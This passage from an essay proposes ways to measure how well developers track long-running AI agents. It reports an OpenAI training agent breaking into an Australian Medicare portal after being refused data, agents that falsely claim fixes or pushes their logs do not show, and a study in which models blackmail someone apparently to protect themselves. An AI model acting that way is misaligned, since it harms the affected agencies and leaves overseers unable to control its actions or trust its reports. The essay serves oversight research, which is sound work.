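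Park and colleagues started from Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan's supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result. Park and colleagues replaced these five stages with seven: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. The assets include guidance that a developer saves to avoid repeating it. Teach comes after Review in the new list, presumably because developers give many of their instructions as corrections.

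Wait is the most useful addition for measuring awareness, because Sheridan's list has no separate stage for someone who has handed over the work and isn't watching it. A developer who is monitoring an agent may answer a question about it wrongly because the display is hard to follow, while one who is waiting may simply not have looked. An experimenter who doesn't record whether the developer was monitoring or waiting could blame the display in both cases.

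The study may understate how much people wait. The researchers prompted anyone who fell silent for long, and needing to keep talking about the agent's work gave participants a reason to look at it. The tasks also had to fit into about 40 minutes, so nobody returned to an agent after several hours away. The researchers explained Sheridan's stages before participants drew their diagrams, which may have influenced the drawings even though participants were free to ignore the stages.

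When Park and colleagues applied their framework to discussions on Reddit, they found developers delegating some of the supervision to other agents. These developers may know about the supervised agent only through the supervising agent's reports. Those reports may be wrong, so an experimenter should score the developer's answers against the supervised agent's log.

Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use Operator and Manus. The participants had little chance to lose track of the agent, because each task lasted only 20 minutes and the interviewer's questions kept drawing their attention back to it. The researchers had also deliberately chosen simple tasks, which people generally completed. Even so, participants found the amount of communication from the agents overwhelming. This could be a bigger problem for someone who has been away and has to find the agent's current state among the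 messages they missed.

Some of the most useful moments for measurement were unplanned. When an agent seemed to have broken down, the interviewer asked participants how they interpreted the problem and what they might do about it. A stall is a good time to ask such questions because the user has to work out whether the agent is still working, has failed or needs something from them, and the experimenter can often check their answer in the log.

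*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interfaces should suit users who check on an hours-long task for a few seconds at a time. A returning user should be able to see the current state without rereading the history. The prototype, Orvlet, reduces each task to a small label at the edge of the screen that shows its status and opens for more detail. A label like this can show that an agent is running, but not that it abandoned its first approach an hour ago. Jin and colleagues present the prototype to illustrate their position, not as evidence of what users understand.

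They also point out that requests from several tasks may arrive together, and that prioritizing one makes the others easy to overlook. A developer with four agents may know a lot about the one that just asked a question and almost nothing about the other three. An experimenter will miss this difference by asking only about the agent on the screen or by averaging the scores for all four.

An experimenter should also distinguish between what users remember when they return and how long they take to catch up. A user who has forgotten everything but can find the agent's current state in ten seconds may supervise better than one who remembers its state from an hour ago and assumes it hasn't changed.

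### Failures that users noticed

Users' reports cover far more agents and tasks than any of these studies, but they can include only failures that somebody noticed. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect. Falsely claiming to have fixed a bug counts as a delegation failure, but being unable to fix it does not.

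The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories and used a language model to search for them, which found them in 4,367 posts, about 3 per cent of the collection. That share is a poor measure of how often agents fail, because people are more likely to post about something unusual or infuriating. The model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a sample of 95 posts. The researchers chose only 25 of those posts at random and took the rest from posts the model had already flagged, so it may have missed a larger share of the failures in the whole collection.

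Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users of agents concrete scenarios to learn how common the failures were and what people thought of them. The scenarios helped because people who were asked to recall failures without any examples often forgot whole types of failure. Users considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. They also rated a failure as easier to notice if they had experienced it than if they only thought it plausible.

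People who have experienced a failure may have learned its signs. But anyone who didn't notice the failure when it happened to them would report never having experienced it, so the "experienced" group contains only people who noticed. They might rate the failure as easy to notice even if the experience taught them nothing.

The same problem affects estimates of how common each failure is. People reported agents running without making progress more often than most other failures, and they reported agents exposing sensitive information least often. Suppose each of these failures happens to 50 out of every 100 users. If nine in ten of those affected notice the stalled agent and one in ten notice the leaked password, 45 users will report the first failure and 5 will report the second.

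When people rate how noticeable a failure is, they are also predicting whether they would notice it themselves, and they may be too optimistic. In the controlled experiment, the 36 programmers left most of the silent flaws uncorrected, and they were usually confident in the result when they did so.

### An agent on a Medicare portal

An organisation can also lose track of its agents. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model on research tasks. According to *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026), one task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. After having trouble getting the figures, the agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems for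 individual claims.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency running the portal keeps for security tip-offs |
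| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable |

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and apologises for its response. It found the Medicare incident only because it reviewed billions of earlier runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In Pew's terms, OpenAI's attainable awareness was high, since it could later reconstruct the break-in from its records, but its actual awareness seems to have been zero for almost eight weeks.

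Even with the records, OpenAI's account of the incident may have changed. In its September email to the agency, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but A News lists credentials among what OpenAI later said the model had accessed. Perhaps the reviewers found more, or "credentials" meant different things in the two statements. An experimenter who takes an answer key from an agent's log may likewise have to correct it after reading the log more closely.

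The cause is harder to establish than the sequence of events. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles says that the agent broke in after the portal refused it certain information. To test whether the refusal caused the break-in, OpenAI would have to rerun the task in a safe copy of the portal that provided the information.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in ways it isn't meant to. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said this had allowed the company to report another incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. The Medicare report took 12 weeks, and the alarm explains only part of the difference. About four of those weeks passed after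 OpenAI had documented the incident, and the company has since decided to notify those affected before it has all the facts.

The case provides little evidence about an individual user's awareness. The agent's run was one of billions in training and evaluation, so the delay isn't comparable to a user looking away from a screen. The case also doesn't show whether someone reading the trace would have noticed the agent moving from public statistics to internal files, or understood what that meant.

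The break-in was also discovered partly by luck. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports Kwon's agreement that nobody might have discovered it if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents.

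## A design for testing users during a long delegated task

None of the studies described so far asked people questions with checkable answers while an agent spent hours working for them. The design proposed here would do that by combining those studies' methods with recent techniques for rerunning a language-model agent from a saved point. It has no results yet.

An agent spends about four hours moving a web shop's code from one payment library to another. Participants are developers who already use coding agents. They do other work in the meantime and can check on the agent whenever they like. Half of them see the agent's ordinary trace. The other half see the same trace plus a panel that gathers the changed files, test results and planned steps in one place. The panel only rearranges information from the trace, so participants can answer every question with either display.

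The experimenter should record four runs in advance and play one back to each participant at its original speed, because live runs would all differ and each would need its own answer key. Participants know that they are watching a recording. They can accept or refuse the agent's requests, and a second recording shows what the agent did after a refusal, but they can't redirect it in any other way. This limited control makes the task less like real delegation, as does the unfamiliar code, though half an hour with the repository beforehand would help participants get to know the code.

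### When to ask

Participants answer questions at four moments:

| Moment | When the questions appear | What the answers show |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-run | At a random time in the second hour | What users know while busy with something else |
| Return | When a user reopens the agent's window after at least half an hour away | What they remember and how fast they catch up |
| Approval request | Before the user can accept or refuse | What they know when they decide |
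| End | After the agent's closing report | What they know once they have read the report |

Researchers have questioned people during long tasks before. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military training exercise in which a SAGAT questionnaire appeared on staff members' screens at two fixed times each day. People can prepare for fixed times, so a random time is better for the mid-run questions. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* also reports that SAGAT is more sensitive when the questions come at random times than when they come at the end.

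How a study uses SAGAT seems to affect whether it detects a difference. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SAGAT detected the difference researchers had predicted in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that froze the scenario, analysed each level or question separately and had enough participants. Both figures are probably too high, because studies that find no difference are less likely to be published.

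Knowing what went wrong after a run is also different from being able to step in during it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested language models as supervisors of other agents. One of the best models at diagnosing failed runs afterwards was the weakest of five at intervening during a run. People may be different, but an experimenter shouldn't assume so.

### With the display hidden and with it open

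At each moment, participants answer six questions, two each on the agent's state, reasoning and next actions. They answer one question from each pair from memory, with the recording paused and the agent's window hidden. The window then reappears, and they answer the other three in a timed round, looking up whatever they like. The memory questions come first because participants could otherwise see the answers while looking up something else. Which question in each pair is answered from memory varies between participants, so that neither condition gets the easier questions.

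The open questions matter most for people who have been away. In the first Magentic-UI study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 8 of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later. But one said that if they missed something, "it's hard for me to go back".

Some slow answers probably come from users who are busy rather than users who know little. Strybel et al. cite evidence that response times to questions asked with the display in view predict how well novice air traffic controllers perform, but they also cite studies in which such questions lowered performance and raised workload. Jones and Endsley (2004), in *Use of Real-Time Probes for Measuring Situation Awareness*, found that answers to such questions correlated only weakly with SAGAT scores and also correlated with workload. Participants should press a "ready" button to start the clock, so that it doesn't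 count the time they need to finish a sentence or save a file.

The experimenter can then report how many questions people answered correctly within a time limit, such as 30 seconds at an approval request. Reporting only average response times would reward people who guess quickly.

### Six questions

These are the questions a participant might face on returning to the agent:

| Subject | Question | Answer key |
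|---|---|---|
| State | Which of these eight files differ from the version you handed over? | A comparison of the files |
| State | Have all the tests passed since the agent last changed the code? | The commands it ran and their results |
| Reasoning | Why did the agent write its own code for retrying failed payments, rather than use the new library's? | Reruns with each possible cause removed |
| Reasoning | Why did it leave refunds on the old library, rather than move them with the other payments? | Reruns with each possible cause removed |
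| Next actions | How likely is the agent to edit a test file in its next ten actions, if nobody intervenes? | 20 unchanged reruns |
| Next actions | How likely is it to ask for your approval in its next ten actions, if nobody intervenes? | The same 20 reruns |

The questions should be different at other moments, so that participants don't learn which facts to watch for. Because the agent has stopped by the end, the last two questions would be about what it would do if given a particular further instruction.

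To choose what to test users on, the experimenter can start from a goal-directed task analysis and add decisions that users are likely to care about. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found such decisions by searching real coding sessions for places where the user later objected. In one example, the agent's clean-up of a session risked deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. The experimenter could show pilot participants a finished run and ask what they would have objected to. Someone who knows the code should add decisions the participants overlooked.

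The limit is ten actions because an agent's path quickly becomes hard to predict. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen first action and let the agent continue. At each of the next three steps, the agent made the same choice as in the original run only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Reruns that start without such a disturbance should match the original for longer, but even a well-informed user could say little about what the agent will be doing in an hour.

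### Why the agent's own account can't be the answer key

The agent's plans, reports and stated reasons are a convenient but unreliable source of correct answers to questions about state, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich show. In one session the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. When the researchers gave a language model only the reports and asked it to reconstruct what kinds of action the agents had taken, its reconstructions scored an average of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

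Using a language model to check the report against the log isn't reliable either. In a sample of 99 claims, the researchers' model marked 67 per cent as supported by the log, while a human coder marked only 36 per cent. For the first two questions in the table, the experimenter should compare the files directly and look up which tests ran. The log can also be wrong about what an action did. For example, Magentic-UI logged that it had added three items to a cart, but the cart held two.

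Plans are no better as an answer key for the agent's next actions. The agents abandoned 28 per cent of their planned steps on average. In 535 sessions, the agent produced both a formal task list and a plan in ordinary prose, and the two overlapped little, so it can also be unclear which plan to use.

An agent often writes its reasons before it acts, but those reasons may not be what led to its decision, so they have to be tested. D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPTS*, a framework for designing agents, suggest that an agent could explain itself through a "faithful" chain of thought, meaning written reasoning that reflects how it reached its decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. By altering that activity, they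 reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested stated reasons more directly, using a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. It measured how much each sentence in a model's reasoning affected the outcome by regenerating the rest of the reasoning 100 times from that sentence. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" made almost no difference, while sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. A user who read that trace and answered that the model acted to protect itself would probably be wrong. The study used one artificial scenario and four models, so it doesn't show how often a coding agent's stated reasons mislead, but the experimenter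 can't assume those reasons are right.

### Finding the cause by rerunning the agent

A better answer key comes from removing the supposed cause and letting the agent decide again, as suggested earlier for the rover. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted one document from a search agent's results, kept everything before that step the same and let the agent continue. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) edited prompts in a similar way. One model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the mistake.

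For the payment code, the experimenter restores the run to a point before the agent learned any of the facts that might have led to its decision, then reruns it 20 times for each version. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Change made before the rerun | Reruns in which the agent wrote its own retry code |
|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 |
| A test of slow payments passes instead of failing | 4 of 20 |
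| The shop's coding guide no longer discourages using library features | 17 of 20 |
| The library's manual no longer calls its retry feature experimental | 12 of 20 |

Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as making a real difference if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and no difference if the change is 15 points or less. By that rule, the failing test was a cause (a drop of 70 points) and the coding guide was not (a change of 5 points). The manual's effect falls between the two thresholds, so the experimenter should leave it out of the question.

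Suppose the agent wrote in its trace that it was following the coding guide. The guide is then a good wrong answer to offer, because a participant who chooses it has read the trace correctly but been misled by it. The trace must also show the failing test, or participants could not have known the right answer.

The unchanged reruns matter because an agent may decide differently the second time by chance. Canale and Soulis account for this by subtracting the success rate of the unchanged reruns from that of the changed ones. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes an agent that fixed a bug after reading a test file, but failed on a second run when it read the documentation instead. The paper warns that one such pair doesn't establish what caused the difference.

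If no single change makes a difference, two facts may each have been enough to produce the decision, as with the rover's low battery and rough ground. Further reruns can remove both facts at once. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) also offers a way to divide responsibility among several steps that together caused a failure.

If the experimenter restarts the agent an hour before a decision, it may take another route and never face that decision. If the experimenter restarts it just before the decision and edits only its record to show that the test passed, the repository will still contain the failure, a combination that could not have arisen naturally. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, recommend either restarting before the event or changing the record and the environment together. Decisions that closely follow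 their likely causes are therefore the easiest to ask about.

A saved copy may also fail to reproduce the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed a problem. But they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The researchers had saved the files but not the position in the random number sequence that determined the failures. Once they restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

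That test used a fixed program in place of a language model. A model that runs on a company's servers can answer differently each time even at its most predictable setting, as Shah notes, so an exact match may be impossible. The experimenter can still check whether the agent took each action about as often in the recorded runs as in the reruns. If it takes some action in 70 per cent of the reruns from each of ten saved points, it should have taken that action at about seven of those points in the recorded runs.

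### Scoring a forecast

For questions about next actions, the experimenter restarts the agent 20 times from the moment of the question and lets it take ten actions each time. If it edits a test file in 14 of the 20 reruns, the key is 14/20 = 0.70. The score is the squared penalty used earlier for Ana's prediction about the drone, averaged over the reruns. Suppose a user puts the chance at 0.20:

expected squared error = 0.70 × (1 − 0.20)² + 0.30 × (0 − 0.20)² = 0.448 + 0.012 = 0.46

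Even a user who knew the agent perfectly couldn't score zero, because the agent itself is unpredictable. The best possible answer is 0.70:

expected squared error = 0.70 × (1 − 0.70)² + 0.30 × (0 − 0.70)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

The difference, 0.25, is due to the user's mistake. It always equals the squared distance between the answer and the key, here (0.70 − 0.20)². Researchers should report this difference because the best possible score varies between questions.

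Scores based on the recorded run alone would depend too much on luck. If the agent happened not to edit a test file, the user who said 0.20 would be penalised 0.04 and the user who said 0.70 would be penalised 0.49, although the second user knew the agent better.

This method has two weaknesses. First, a user who knows nothing and always answers 0.50 loses only 0.04 on this question compared with the best answer. That loss rises to about 0.20 if the key is 0.05 or 0.95, so the set should include plenty of questions about actions that are very likely or very unlikely. Second, the key is only an estimate. With 14 of 20 reruns, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.85, so a user who says 0.60 may be closer to the truth than the key. But on average this uncertainty adds only about 0.01 to each user's measured error, which matters little when comparing groups.

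### How many people

To compare the two displays, the experimenter first has to decide how small a difference is worth detecting. If d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The formula gives 63 people per group for d = 0.5 and 25 for d = 0.8. A more exact calculation gives 64 and 26. For d = 0.3, the study would need about 175 per group.

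Testing 128 people, 64 per display, is a reasonable choice. The smaller study, with 52 people, would often miss effects that matter to a designer. Even the larger study has only four recorded runs, so a panel that helps in all four may still fail with an agent that makes different kinds of mistakes. Recording more runs and showing each to fewer people would give broader evidence but require more answer keys.

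### Objections

The questions may teach people to watch the agent, as they probably did in the first squad-robot experiment. To measure this, half the participants with each display should get no questions until the end. If their final scores are much lower than those of the people questioned earlier, the earlier questions changed how people supervised. This leaves only 32 people per display to answer the earlier questions, so comparisons between displays on those questions can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

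Reruns also cost money. Each moment needs 20 reruns for the forecasts and 80 for each of the two reasoning questions, or 180 in total. Four moments in each of four recorded runs would need 2,880 reruns. If every participant had a separate live run, the total would be 57,600. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on a complete investigation of one behaviour, but most of their prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations, and a coding agent that has worked for two hours has a much longer history for the model to process at every step. The experimenter can save money by stopping each rerun as soon as the agent has made the decision in question.

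The agent's environment may also have changed between the recording and the rerun. A software package may have been updated, or the agent may already have sent an email that can't be recalled. Shah doesn't attempt to rerun agents whose tools have real side effects, and uses stand-ins that always give the same response. The web shop would need stand-ins for the payment company, the mail server and the source of new packages. This limits the design to tasks an experimenter can copy in full, which excludes much of what agents do on live websites.

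The most serious objection is that some users need only the result. A developer who can test the finished code thoroughly and undo every change may not need to know why the agent wrote its own retry code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that how far an agent had strayed from its plan didn't predict whether the developer later changed its code (an odds ratio of 1.00, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.35). It may therefore often be harmless for a developer not to know that the agent strayed from its plan.

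The study should record people's decisions alongside their answers to find out when knowledge of the agent matters. At the approval request, for example, the agent might ask to delete the old library while refunds still depend on it. At the end, participants could decide whether to accept code with a seeded fault that the existing tests don't catch. Sun and colleagues made such faults by changing a documented behaviour, then checking that the ordinary tests still passed and a special test failed. If people who know little about the agent still refuse the deletion and find the fault, the experimenter shouldn't count their low scores as poor supervision. The approval request is the harder case, because a user who looks only at the result won't see the broken refunds until the library is gone.
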